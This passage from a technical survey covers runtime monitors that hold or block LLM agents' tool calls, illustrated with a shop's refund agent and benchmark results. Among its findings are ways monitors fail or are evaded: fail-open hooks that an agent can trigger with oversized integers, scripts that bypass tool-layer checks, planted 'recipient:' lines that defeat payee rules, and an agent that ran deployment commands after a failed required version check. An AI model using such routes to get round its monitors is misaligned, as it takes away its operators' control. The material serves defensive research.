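The protocol adapters hold a request only if the operator has configured them to. In passive mode, the MCP adapter reports a tool call before it runs but doesn't hold it, so an early report doesn't prove that the call is waiting for the monitor. The refund agent's refund tool has to sit behind a boundary that can hold calls, because a report that the payment provider has already paid comes too late to stop the refund.

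Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, compared four places to hold a call in Oathpost, a governance system of Shaw's own design:

| Place | What it receives | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool, inside the agent's process | all arguments, but no network destination | 39.5 ms |
| Hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call | the tool name and input that the agent reports | 43.9 ms |
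| Proxy on the network path | the destination and the top-level fields of the request | 54.7 ms |
| Gateway in front of an MCP server | the tool name and arguments | 91.8 ms |

When a place could carry all the information in a test case, it gave the same decision as the wrapper, except in five cases with very large numbers. But as tested, the hook could not carry all the information in 1,188 of the 1,540 cases (77%), the gateway in 1,195 and the proxy in 367. Most of the gaps for the hook and the gateway came from the way Shaw's test software presented the calls, so 77% overstates the limits of hooks in general. The proxy's gaps are real limits. For example, an HTTP request has no field for who delegated a task to whom. A proxy in front of the shop's payment provider would have a similar problem, since it would receive the order number and the amount but not the customer's "yes" in the chat.

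### When the record contains enough

Ferrando gives an exact condition for when a monitor receives enough information. Let H be the set of histories that can occur, obs(h) what the monitor receives of history h, and b(h) the correct answer. The observation is sufficient if, for all h and h′ in H,

obs(h) = obs(h′) implies b(h) = b(h′).

Any two histories that the monitor cannot distinguish must have the same correct answer. Otherwise, the monitor gives both the same answer and is wrong about one of them. If the condition holds, each view has only one correct answer, so a monitor could in principle always be right.

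Suppose the shop removes order numbers from the events, perhaps for privacy, and passes on only the names of the tools:

| Customer agrees to | Agent attempts | Correct answer | What the monitor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund of order 7731 | refund of order 7731 | allow | confirmation, refund |
| refund of order 7731 | refund of order 7732 | refuse | confirmation, refund |

A better formula cannot fix this, because the difference is no longer in the data. If the monitor refused both refunds to be safe, it would also block every legitimate refund.

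Ferrando tested the same failure on an agent that must get approval for an incident before sending a report about it. When the events included the incident's identifier, two monitors together blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both permitted ones. Without the identifier, an approval for incident A let through a report on incident B. When the ordering monitor received only the MCP events, it had no record of the approvals, which happened in LangGraph, so it blocked both permitted reports. The test used eight scripted requests, so it shows that missing information can cause these failures but doesn't measure how often they happen.

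Whether a view is sufficient also depends on which histories can occur. If every conversation concerns a single order and has its own monitor, the monitor can check the confirmation rule without the order number. If the shop later lets customers raise two orders in one chat, the same monitor starts to approve the wrong refunds, even though the rule and the recording software haven't changed. An operator therefore has to check again that the view is sufficient whenever the agent's job changes.

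The monitor doesn't need all the raw data. A separate program can check the customer's login and pass on only "verified", so the monitor never handles a password, but it then depends on that program being right. In another of Ferrando's tests, a report that contained a secret was mislabeled as containing none. The monitor that received only the label let the report through, but a second monitor that read the text detected the secret.

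### Attempts and effects

An attempt is a request by the agent, and an effect is the change that results if the request goes through. Many attempts never become effects. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a replay of runs recorded without an active guard on τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The paper's rules would have denied hundreds of calls, but only 33 of those had executed and changed anything.

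A monitor that treats a blocked attempt as a completed action can shut the agent down. Suppose the enforcement point blocks a refund because the customer has not yet agreed to it. No money has moved, so the agent asks the customer, who agrees, and tries again. But the three-state monitor for the confirmation rule never leaves "violated", so the enforcement point blocks this attempt and every later one for the same order. If the shop's policy blocks all calls while any monitor reports a violation, the agent cannot even message the customer. The monitor correctly recorded an improper attempt, but that attempt does not make the new refund unsafe.

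Ferrando solves this by checking the pending action against the effects that have already completed. Let u be the sequence of completed effects, x the pending effect and L the set of safe sequences. The gate allows x if u followed by x is in L. A blocked attempt leaves u unchanged, so the second refund passes once the customer's agreement is on record. Resetting the monitor after each block would also let the agent continue, but it would delete the record of earlier refunds, and the agent could then refund the same kettle twice. Blocked attempts belong in a separate log because they are still evidence about the agent, and a divergence score could count them.

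Sometimes nobody can tell whether an attempted action took effect. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that a response can time out after the write has gone through. The agent then gets an error even though the customer has the 40 euros, and a monitor that counts only confirmed payments would allow a second refund. *Agenra* (2026), a language and monitor for authorizing agents' calls, avoids this by using up the approval and the quota before the tool runs. But if the payment did fail, the customer has to agree again.

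### When blocking prevents every unsafe effect

Ferrando proves that a gate keeps every sequence of completed effects safe under four conditions:

- Every effect passes through a boundary that can hold it.
- Decisions and effects happen one at a time, so the gate checks the effects that have actually been completed.
- A gate that must answer before release rejects every unsafe effect.
- A rejection or a failure of the monitor blocks the call, and the adapter carries out the block correctly.

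The proof is a short induction, so all the difficulty is in meeting the conditions. The sequence starts empty and safe. A blocked call leaves it unchanged, and a call the gate releases extends it to another safe sequence.

An agent that can write and run its own scripts can easily bypass checks placed on its tools. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) note in *Kairos* that monitors at the tool layer receive only the actions an agent declares. Their system runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine and checks the files and network requests that cross the machine's boundary, where a tool call and a script look the same. *AgentBouncer* (2026) pauses system calls before the operating system's kernel executes them. The refund agent has five tools and cannot run code, so guards around its tools are enough, as long as the key to the payment provider is stored only behind those guards.

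Parallel calls break the requirement that decisions happen one at a time. For example, a customer has already received 150 of the 300 euros allowed in 30 days, and the agent requests refunds of 100 and 90 euros for two other orders in the same turn. Either refund alone would stay within the limit, so if the monitor checks both before the provider has paid either, it approves both and the total reaches 340 euros.

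In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that common frameworks do little to prevent this kind of overlap. Five of the six frameworks tested can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, the pause held only the branch that had asked for approval, and another action in the same step went ahead. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the pause ran during it. If the refund agent requested a refund and the receipt email together, the refund would wait for a manager while the customer received an email saying the money was on its way.

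It is less clear how often agents trigger this. On ten tasks written to elicit such combinations, GPT-4o produced them in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one after another, although an attacker's instructions could reliably make them overlap. Khan's fix is a gate outside the framework that every action has to pass. While one action awaits a decision, the gate holds other actions too.

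Even when a single agent makes one call at a time, somebody else can change the data between the check and the payment, such as a colleague in the shop who refunds the kettle by hand. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes merging the checking and acting tools into one, which closes the gap between the two calls. Zheng and colleagues instead recheck the relevant facts at the moment of the write. They recommend this over checking whether the record has changed at all, because a new delivery address would change the order's record without making the refund wrong.

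The gate rejects only the unsafe effects that its rules cover, and rules have gaps. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, constructed 50 attacks that used values from trusted sources for purposes the user had not authorized. A monitor that checked only where the values came from let all 50 through, and one that also compared them with the user's request let none through. In the shop, another customer's account number would pass a check of its origin because it comes from the shop's own database, but it is the wrong account for the refund.

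### When the monitor gives no answer

When a monitor crashes, times out or returns a garbled reply, a fail-open system lets the call proceed and a fail-closed system blocks it. Only fail-closed behavior meets Ferrando's last condition, but fail-open is a common default.

Claude Code, a coding agent, can run a script called a hook before each tool call. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a hook that crashes or times out does not block the call unless the operator sets the option `onFailure` to "block". A hook that runs properly can still fail to block a call if it exits with code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, because only exit code 2 blocks the call.

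Oathpost also fails open by default, which means the client lets a call run without a decision and notes this in a local journal (*No Decision Without a Record*, 2026). Shaw found that an agent could trigger this itself by including an integer of 2^53 or more in an argument, because the hook could not process the number and never requested a decision. In fail-closed sessions, the hook refused the call but left no record of the decision. In fail-open sessions, it did not stop the call, so the agent could bypass the policy.

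A fail-open component can also prevent later safeguards from working. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines an optional checker in Google's Gemini CLI that uses a model to judge whether a tool call complies with a policy. Five of the checker's six return paths allow the call, including those for an empty reply and a failed request. Two later safeguards would block the call if the checker reported an error, but it returns "allow" instead, so they never take effect.

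Refusing every uncertain effect, however, can stop an agent from doing harmless work. Hempel and colleagues ran a strict version of Kairos that rejected every effect it could not confirm its policy allowed, and the agent completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo. The normal version holds uncertain effects while the agent continues on a copy of its files, and an LLM decides later, with more evidence, whether to allow them. That raised completion to 85.1%, compared with 82.7% with no defense, and cut successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The strict version was no better at stopping attacks. The refund agent would benefit less from this delay, because its next step is to tell the customer that the shop has paid.

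The shop can choose, for each tool, whether the agent may keep using it while the monitor is down. Letting the agent read orders during a ten-minute outage does little harm, but refunds should wait.

### Five generic rules on recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues studied how well ordering rules work on the records that researchers already have. They replayed three public collections of agent runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic. The main AgentDojo results come from recordings of GPT-4o from May 2024, and the other recordings are also of older models. The study therefore provides evidence about monitors and records, but little about how current agents behave. Because no agent ran during the study, it also cannot show what an agent does after a monitor blocks it.

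The five rules all have the same form,

always (risky(a) → once in the past, approved(a)),

and differ only in the kind of risky action:

| Kind of action | Typical words in the tool's name |
|---|---|
| Destroying data | delete, cancel, purge |
| Removing protection | disable, unlock |
| Committing money | transfer, pay |
| Sending data out | send, share, upload |
| Changing a device or a setting | set, execute, adjust |

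A run counts as flagged if at least one rule fires:

| Collection | Bad runs flagged | Acceptable runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attacks assembled from harmless-looking calls | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | the collection has none |
| R-Judge, records labelled safe or unsafe | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

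Detection on R-Judge is low because the harm in most of its unsafe cases is in what the agent writes, such as bad advice or a breach of privacy, which no rule about the order of calls can detect. The false alarm rate on AgentDojo is based on only 123 runs and has a 95% interval of 22% to 38%. Across 22 models in AgentDojo, detection ranged from 48% to 92% and false alarms from 17% to 35%. Kekatos and colleagues consider the five rules suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking calls.

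AgentDojo's banking tasks are the closest to refunds. In those tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of acceptable runs (19 of 24). The attacker wants the agent to move money, which is also the agent's job. In the travel tasks, where agents seldom pay or send anything, the rules caught 16.5% of successful attacks and flagged 11.1% of acceptable runs.

The alarms left little time to react. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In 17.7%, a rule first fired at that call, and in 29.9% none fired. On STAC, the first alarm came at the final call in 61.5% of attacks and earlier in only 11.8%. An alarm at the harmful call is early enough for an enforcement point that holds the call, but a monitor that only notifies a person would usually be too late.

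A small mistake in turning tool names into events also reduced detection in the Slack tasks. The software identified approvals by searching tool names for certain words, including "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "slack". Whenever an agent invited somebody to Slack or removed somebody from it, the software recorded an approval, which prevented the rules from triggering for the rest of the run. Correcting the mistake raised detection in these tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%. Operators can avoid this guesswork by naming events explicitly when they build the tools.

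### What missing approvals and timestamps do to a rule

The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the five rules fire on every risky action in them. A list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts on these recordings, even though the rules are written to depend on what happened earlier in the run.

Better record-keeping would not have helped in AgentDojo, because each run has only one user message, which states the task. The user therefore has no chance to approve anything the agent proposes later. STAC has several user messages per run, but its attacks work by introducing the harmful step without going back to the user. Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages for words that grant permission and found them before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 runs.

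They then ran the same search on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers of a shop or an airline and must get confirmation before changing anything. Of its 1,980 recorded runs, 52.5% contained explicit permission before such a change. The refund agent's traces should look more like these, so an ordering rule is much more likely to work for that agent than the AgentDojo results suggest. This remains untested, because τ-bench has no attacks to detect.

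All three attack collections record the order of calls but no timestamps, so they cannot be used to test limits such as "at most 300 euros in 30 days". Kekatos and colleagues therefore had to write their own logs to test timed rules. One rule allows an export of data only within 24 hours of the person's consent. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export at 48 hours. This shows that the language can express such rules, but not how many real violations they would catch.

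### Tracing where a payee came from

Some relevant history was in the recordings after all. Consider two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, the email is a supplier's invoice, and the supplier's account appears among the past transactions. In the other, an attacker's email asks for "the March difference", and the account number appears only in that email. The calls are the same, but a rule can tell the runs apart by where the payee came from:

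always (transfer(p) → once in the past, known_payee(p)).

A payee counts as known if earlier data listed the account as a sender or recipient. In the banking runs, the generic payment rule used alone caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44.0% of acceptable runs (11 of 25). The payee rule caught 70.0% and flagged 24.0% (6 of 25). A similar rule for email recipients cut false alarms in office tasks from 15.2% to 10.9%, but also lowered detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

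Because 25 runs are very few, Kekatos and colleagues pooled 700 acceptable banking runs from all the models. The payee rule removed 75 false alarms in these runs. It could not have added any, since it only fires where the generic rule does, so the highly significant test result they report means little. The size of the reduction is more informative, at about 11 percentage points, roughly half of what the GPT-4o runs suggest.

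The rule also has a serious weakness, because attackers can write into the history it relies on. The software treated an account as known if its number had appeared after a label such as "recipient:". Kekatos and colleagues took each attack that the rule had flagged and added one line in that format naming the attacker's account. The alarm disappeared in 94.0% of the 403 banking attacks. In the office tasks, a line naming the attacker's address removed 99.0% of 203 alarms. A line that looked like part of a forwarded message worked equally well, but a mention in ordinary prose had no effect.

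Their repair accepts an account only if it appears in the answer to a lookup that the agent itself made:

known_payee(p) holds if, once in the past, lookup(t) was followed by result(t, p).

Under the repaired rule, a planted tool result no longer counts because it doesn't correspond to any lookup. None of the planted lines worked against this rule, which flagged exactly as many attacks and acceptable runs as before. The weak and repaired rules performed identically on recordings without planted lines, so an operator who tests only on such recordings can't tell which rule is in use.

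Kekatos and colleagues note that the repair fails if an attacker can forge the lookup or take over the tool that answers it. Opening an email is also a real lookup, so a line planted in the email's body might still pass unless the monitor distinguishes between text that outsiders wrote and fields that a tool filled in. For refunds, the shop can require that the account come from the payment field of the order record, and ignore any account number in the customer's messages.

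### What to record

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event. For the refund of the kettle, they could look like this:

| Field | Example | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 14:32:07 | rates, budgets and deadlines |
| Actor | refund agent | who made the call |
| Tool | issue refund | which tools the agent may use |
| Action | payment | rules for a whole class of tools |
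| Object | order 7731 | no second refund of the same order |
| Recipient | customer 208's card | the right person gets the money |
| Source | payment field of the order record | where the card number came from |
| Approval ID | the customer's "yes" at step 3 | agreement to this refund |
| Session ID | this conversation | approvals from other conversations do not count |
| State before | delivered, not refunded | whether the refund is still due |
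| State after | refunded | what actually changed |
| Trust domain | the shop's order system | whether outsiders could have written the data |

The three attack collections lack timestamps, approval and session IDs, states and trust domains. Agent software has all of this information when it makes the call, so recording it adds little overhead. But a field for approvals stays empty if the agent never gives the customer a chance to approve.

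The refund envelope needs two more fields, the amount and the outcome. The monitor needs the amount to check the agreement clause and the budget. The outcome field records whether the enforcement point blocked the call, the provider declined it, the payment went through, or no answer came. The monitor needs this field because blocked and declined refunds leave the same state after the call, but only a blocked refund is evidence of misbehavior.

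Standard logging tools may not record everything needed to check the rules. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that agent logs commonly include inputs and outputs, but less often include the permissions behind an action or the links between one agent's actions and another's.

The record also needs testing, because it can be wrong without changing a verdict. When Shaw deliberately made the interception software drop the arguments of calls, the decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases. Only comparing the original request with the recorded one revealed the fault. The shop can check its own record by regularly comparing the amounts in its trace with the payment provider's statement.

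## Checking ordering and timing rules during execution

A monitor can check most ordering rules using only a small summary of the past. Rereading the whole trace before each refund would keep getting slower, because the trace grows with every call and rules about refunds may reach back weeks.

### Keeping a summary instead of the trace

Ferrando treats every monitor as a state machine, so the design problem is what to store in the state. Take a conversation about a single order, where a refund needs an earlier confirmation. Let c(t) be true if the customer confirms at step t, and let O(t) be true if the customer has confirmed at step t or at any step before it. Then

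O(t) = c(t) or O(t − 1), with O(0) = false.

The monitor updates O at every event and allows a refund only while O is true. It can then discard the event, because O is a single bit that holds everything the rule needs from the past.

Customers also change their minds. Let w(t) be true if the customer withdraws the confirmation at step t. The condition "the customer has confirmed and has not withdrawn since" becomes

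S(t) = c(t) or (S(t − 1) and not w(t)), with S(0) = false.

Havelund and Roşu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, automatically generate monitors from rules written as formulas about past events. At each event, the monitor computes the value of each part of the formula from the current event and the values at the previous step. The memory and time needed per event depend on the length of the rule, so checking the ten-thousandth call takes no more of either than checking the first.

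### Adding a clock and an order number

Suppose a confirmation is valid for 15 minutes and a conversation can cover two orders. The table compares three monitors on one trace. The first stores a single bit, the second stores the time of the latest confirmation, and the third stores that time separately for each order.

| Step | Time | Event | One bit | With a time window | With a window and order numbers |
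|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00 | customer confirms 7731 | | | |
| 2 | 14:04 | agent attempts refund of 7731 | allow | allow | allow |
| 3 | 14:06 | agent attempts refund of 7732 | allow | allow | refuse |
| 4 | 14:08 | customer confirms 7732 | | | |
| 5 | 14:25 | agent attempts refund of 7732 | allow | refuse | refuse |
| 6 | 14:26 | customer confirms 7732 again | | | |
| 7 | 14:27 | agent attempts refund of 7732 | allow | allow | allow |

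To check the time window, the monitor only needs to store a timestamp instead of the bit and do one subtraction per refund. It can discard earlier confirmations because they expire before the latest one.

Other time windows require the monitor to store more. If the shop required a cooling-off period, so that the customer must have confirmed between 1 and 24 hours ago, the latest confirmation could be too recent while an older one still counts, so the monitor would have to keep every confirmation from the last hour, plus the latest one before that. For the budget of 300 euros in 30 days, the monitor must keep a list of all the customer's refunds in that period, because each drops out of the total on a different date. The monitor adds and removes each refund only once, so updating the total takes little time, but the list grows with the number of refunds in the window.

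To track confirmations by order number, the monitor needs a table of timestamps instead of a single one. Looking up an order takes about the same time however long the table is, so the table's length mainly affects memory use. If customers confirm refunds for 10,000 orders a day and confirmations never expire, the table gains 3.65 million entries a year. With a 15-minute window, the monitor can delete expired entries and holds about 104 at a time if the confirmations are spread evenly over the day. The ban on refunding an order twice has no window, so it needs a permanent record, which the shop's order database can supply.

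*Monitoring Metric First-Order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) covers the general case. "Metric" means that the operators have time limits, and "first-order" means that the rules can contain variables such as an order number. MonPoly, the monitor that Kekatos and colleagues ran on recorded traces, checks rules written in this logic. For each part of a formula, it computes a table of the values that make that part true, and it combines the tables much as a database does. The amount of computation therefore depends on the data as well as the rule, and a rule that relates several variables can require combining large tables. The tables must also be finite. A table of all order numbers without a confirmation would be infinite, so the rule has to limit its check for missing confirmations to a finite set, such as the orders the agent is trying to refund.

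To check a rule with a future deadline, such as "an email follows each refund within 3 steps", the monitor keeps a countdown for every refund that still lacks its email. When a countdown runs out, the rule has been broken, but the shop has already paid the refund.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, analyzed monitors whose only response to a violation is to stop the program. His security automaton receives each action before it happens and halts the run if the action is not allowed in the current state. Li and colleagues note that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from the actions so far, and halting cuts off every continuation, including any that would have repaired the violation. Halting is therefore justified only if the next action would make the violation irreparable.

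Halting a run can satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. Suppose a rule requires the agent to email the customer within three calls after issuing a refund. If the agent makes two other calls first, a security automaton would halt the run before it makes a third, so the agent never misses the deadline but the customer doesn't get the email.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a monitor that can also suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action that the program did not request. The monitor's output must always obey the policy, and a run that already obeys the policy must keep its meaning. Without the second requirement, a monitor could enforce a ban on refunds by suppressing every call the agent makes.

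With these powers, a monitor can enforce "every refund has an email" even without a deadline. It holds the refund until the agent requests the email, then releases both. If the agent never requests the email, the shop doesn't pay the refund.

This solution can fail with an LLM agent because the theory treats the program as a stream of actions that the monitor edits, but an agent reads the result of each call before it chooses the next. The refund agent waits for the payment result before it writes the email, so if the monitor held the payment until the email was written, neither would happen. If the monitor instead returned a made-up "paid", the agent might tell the customer that the money was on its way. The monitor should therefore report truthfully that it suppressed the call, with a reply such as "not executed: the customer has not confirmed order 7732".

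Insertion is useful only when the monitor has a correct action to insert. For example, the monitor can send a missing receipt from a template, but it cannot supply a missing confirmation because only the customer can give one.

### Three ways to check a call

AgentSpec, VIGIL and Agent-C can all refuse a call before it runs. They differ in how they use the history and in what the agent can do after a refusal. The attempt to refund order 7732 at step 3 of the trace above shows how each works.

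Wang and colleagues' AgentSpec interrupts the agent's loop before an action, after its result and at the end of the task. At each point, it runs the predicates of the rules whose trigger matches. Its responses to a violation include two of the powers described above, ending the run and inserting a predefined action. It can also report the violation to the agent's LLM, which then plans a different action. The predicate's own code must determine whether the customer confirmed order 7732.

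VIGIL converts the trace into a list of facts and asks a solver whether they contradict the rule. Its solver, Z3, determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. For step 3, the rule becomes

refund at step 3 → (step 1 confirms 7732) or (step 2 confirms 7732).

The facts include a confirmation of 7731 at step 1, a refund at step 2 and a refund of 7732 at step 3. They make the rule's left side true and both options on its right side false, so they contradict the rule. The solver returns a smallest set of conditions that conflict with the facts, which identifies step 3 as the call to block. VIGIL queries the solver once per rule.

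The solver does no real search here, because the trace already fixes every value. A simple loop over the events would reach the same verdict. VIGIL also builds each query from the whole trace, so the work can grow with the square of the trace's length. A trace of 1,000 events, for example, has 499,500 pairs of an earlier and a later event. A monitor that stores the latest confirmation for each order needs one lookup. VIGIL's approach is more flexible, however, because the same procedure handles every rule in its language and identifies the event at fault.

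Agent-C works while the LLM is still writing the call. The model writes the tool's name and then its arguments, and Agent-C checks the type of each argument as it appears. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up any data the rules refer to, such as the order's owner, and adds the call to the trace. It then uses Z3 to check whether any continuation of that trace could satisfy the rules. No continuation could do so for the refund of 7732, so Agent-C discards the text back to the tool name and has the model write a new call, with a penalty on repeating the old one. After a set number of failures, Agent-C puts an error message into the model's input.

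Agent-C allows a call only if its solver finds that compliance is still possible, so it blocks the call if the solver runs out of time. A required email that hasn't been sent does not block a refund, because the agent can still send it. Agent-C checks such obligations again when the agent tries to finish, and marks the run as ending in error if any remain unmet. The proof of compliance covers only runs that end normally.

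Backtracking requires access to the model's next-word probabilities, which commercial providers do not fully expose. For Claude and GPT-5, Kamath and colleagues therefore discard the whole call and prompt the model again. They compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Conformance was 100% with both because each call is checked before execution. Backtracking made recovery from a refused call more efficient, raising task success on the shop tasks from 36.5% to 42.1% and cutting the amount of text the model generated by 40%.

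In one test task with such a recovery, a customer gave an order number and wanted to exchange two glass tea kettles. Qwen3-8B tried to read the order at once, and Agent-C refused because the model had not identified the customer. On its next attempt, the model looked the customer up by name and postal code, then completed the exchange.

### How many violations they caught

Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with Progent and two other monitors on 152 recorded runs covering documents, operations and engineering tasks. Some recordings came from an existing collection, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the others. The judge in the table is Claude Opus 4.6, which received the whole trace and the policy.

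| Monitor | Violations caught (of 72) | Acceptable runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| LLM as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The order number in the refund rule corresponds to what Li and colleagues call argument grounding. When they removed argument grounding, so that rules could refer to actions but not to the values in them, the share of violations caught fell from 95.8% to 63.9%, which is good evidence that a monitor needs variables.

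The gap between VIGIL and AgentSpec is harder to interpret. When a policy depended on much earlier events, Li and colleagues gave AgentSpec an approximation that used only the pending action. But AgentSpec's predicates receive the trace so far, so a programmer can write one that checks for an earlier confirmation. The 34 violations therefore show how well AgentSpec works without memory. Li and colleagues also selected runs in a way that favored trace monitors, because they kept a violation only if they could identify the responsible events in the trace.

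Keeping a record of earlier calls makes little difference when a single call is enough to reveal the violation. On AgentDojo, VIGIL caught 298 of 300 violations, the LLM judge caught 297 and AgentSpec caught 290. On SafeAgentBench, a collection of household robot tasks, VIGIL caught 234 of 248 and AgentSpec caught 231.

Li and colleagues also tested VIGIL on 216 runs that used instruction packages companies ship for agents. They confirmed 34 of its 44 alerts as violations. One package from Databricks required the agent to stop immediately if a command-line tool was older than version 0.292.0. The agent checked the version, did not get the required result and ran the deployment commands anyway. To catch this, the rule has to require that the earlier check succeeded, because a rule that required only a check would have allowed the commands.

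Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on 750 risky coding instructions, using rules they wrote from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. The agent complied and tried to run a program in 422 cases, and AgentSpec flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. In two of the 25 categories, inspection showed that the programs did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Leaving out those two categories raises the share to 91%, which fits the paper's claim of "over 90%". The researchers then reviewed the 333 flagged programs as a user would and let 58 run because they judged them harmless. Since every instruction was risky, the test does not measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

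With AgentSpec, the robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions in any of the ten categories. Without it, the robot carried out as many as 79% of the instructions in a category, the figure for breaking or dropping things. With rules for the driving software Apollo, the vehicle obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. The rules did this well partly because they matched the test cases. For example, one rule about what the robot may pour liquid onto covered 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks.

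Kamath and colleagues ran Agent-C live on the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. They repeated the experiments three times. There were 115 ordinary shop tasks and 50 for the airline, and they added 17 tasks for each in which the customer pursues something the policy forbids. Conformance is the share of runs that follow the policy. Task success counts a run only if it both completes the task and conforms. These are the results on ordinary tasks:

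| Model and setting | Conformance without → with Agent-C | Task success without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

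The paper's main result is that conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, across ordinary and hostile tasks combined. Sonnet broke the policy on 45 tasks, and 22 of those were among the 34 hostile tasks, so a shop with mostly honest customers should expect a smaller improvement.

On the ordinary shop tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec reached 84.1% conformance. DynaGuard, a smaller LLM that reads the policy and judges each call, reached 77.1%. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so their comparison, like Li and colleagues', depends partly on how well a competing team used AgentSpec.

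### What enforcement costs the agent

A refusal can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. In Wang and colleagues' robot tests, success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Li and colleagues used recordings, so they could not observe whether an agent recovers after VIGIL blocks a call.

Agent-C, by contrast, appears to raise task success. The paper reports an increase from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Weighting the shop and airline results by their number of tasks gives lower success rates, which rise from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, a gain of about three points for each.

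Part of that gain may come from the definition of success. An unrestricted agent that completes an exchange without first identifying the customer scores zero. If Agent-C makes it identify the customer first, the same exchange counts as a success, although the customer gets the same result. The figures therefore show that an agent can remain useful under strict rules if it can try again, but not that agents complete more tasks under enforcement.

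A poor judge can sharply reduce an agent's task success. With DynaGuard, Qwen3-32B succeeded on 9.6% of shop tasks, compared with 25.5% without a monitor. On the airline tasks with the same model, AgentSpec had slightly higher task success than Agent-C (38.7% against 35.8%), but only 79.3% of AgentSpec's runs conformed.

The delays are acceptable for customer service:

| System | Time for the checks | Effect on a whole task |
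|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate the predicates | negligible next to tasks of 10 to 25 seconds |
| VIGIL | 0.27 seconds in the solver | 4.38 seconds per trace, 4.05 of them for an LLM to translate the policy |
| Agent-C | part of generating the call | 480 seconds instead of 333 with Qwen3-32B |

Operators can avoid most of VIGIL's delay by translating the policy in advance. The 44% increase for Agent-C includes both the checks and the extra work after refusals. AgentSpec's checks take milliseconds, but tasks in the same experiment took 23% longer with AgentSpec than without it. Most of that extra time probably came from the agent's retries.

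### What 100% conformance means

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the rules, it still satisfies them after any call that Agent-C allows. They measure conformance by checking finished traces against the specified policies. Given the proof, a correct implementation must score 100%, and a lower score would indicate a bug or a mismatch between the policy and the rules.

The score is a poor guide to whether rules are missing or wrong. Agent-C scored 100% even with the LLM's looser rule for reading customer details, and it would enforce the faulty gift-card condition just as reliably.

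An agent can follow every rule and still fail its task. For example, it can identify the customer and obtain a confirmation, but then exchange a kettle for the wrong model. With Agent-C, about 20% of Sonnet's runs on ordinary shop tasks followed all the rules but failed the task.

The measure of harm depends less on the rules. For each hostile task, the researchers listed by hand the calls that would achieve the customer's forbidden goal. Without Agent-C, Sonnet made those calls in 7 of the 34 tasks. With Agent-C, no model made them in any task. This is evidence that the rules block the attacks they target, but the tasks involve goals that the written policy already forbids. Even for similar attacks, 0 in 34 is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 8%.

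Defenders of the method can reply that a specification can guarantee only compliance with its rules, and that the paper's theorem covers only compliance. A model acting as judge cannot guarantee even that. DynaGuard was given the full policy, but the agent still broke it in nearly a quarter of the ordinary shop runs with Qwen3-32B. If a written rule turns out to be wrong, the shop can correct it once for all later runs.

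This reply convincingly defends enforcement, but it does not justify the paper's phrase "perfect safety". The guarantee is that the agent will not break a rule as written, provided that the records are accurate and every call passes through the check. The shop still has the harder job of finding out whether the rules are right.

### When the conditions are uncertain

The log either contains a confirmation for order 7732 or it doesn't, but there may be no definite answer to whether a customer's messages report a damaged item, and a program that has to interpret them can be wrong. In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) present a monitor for web agents that weighs rules against each other. GPT-4o extracts the rules from policy documents, and the system learns a weight for each rule from real or simulated runs. Chen et al. argue that treating every rule as absolute causes many false alarms,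 because some of the extracted rules are inaccurate and some matter more than others.

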